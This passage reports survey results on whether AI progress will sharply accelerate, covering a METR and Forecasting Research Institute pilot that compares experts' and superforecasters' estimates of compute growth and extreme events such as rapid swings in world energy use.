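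Respondents gave a median probability of 20 percent to a dramatic speed-up in progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80 percent within thirty years. These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though respondents brought forward their forecast for the arrival of such machines by 13 years.

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey on the same subject with the Forecasting Research Institute, covering eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. It measured progress by "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power developers would need to match a newer system using older methods, so it counts both bigger computers and better algorithms.

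The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose it had grown tenfold every year. It would then have grown a millionfold in six years, but at the same rate it would grow only a hundredfold in two. Someone who extended the exponential would therefore answer no, because a yes requires the growth rate to triple. The median expert put the chance of such growth at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 percent.

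The forecasters then gave new estimates, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, though nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. The experts may already have expected AI to pass this test, or may have thought that other obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power, would determine whether progress accelerated.

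The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but disagreed about its effects. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap.

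The survey had only 18 participants, some of whom may have misunderstood the definitions, so these medians could easily change in a larger survey. The participants' written reasons are more informative. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would greatly change energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and they doubted that even AGI could change energy use so quickly, citing physical limits and human intervention.
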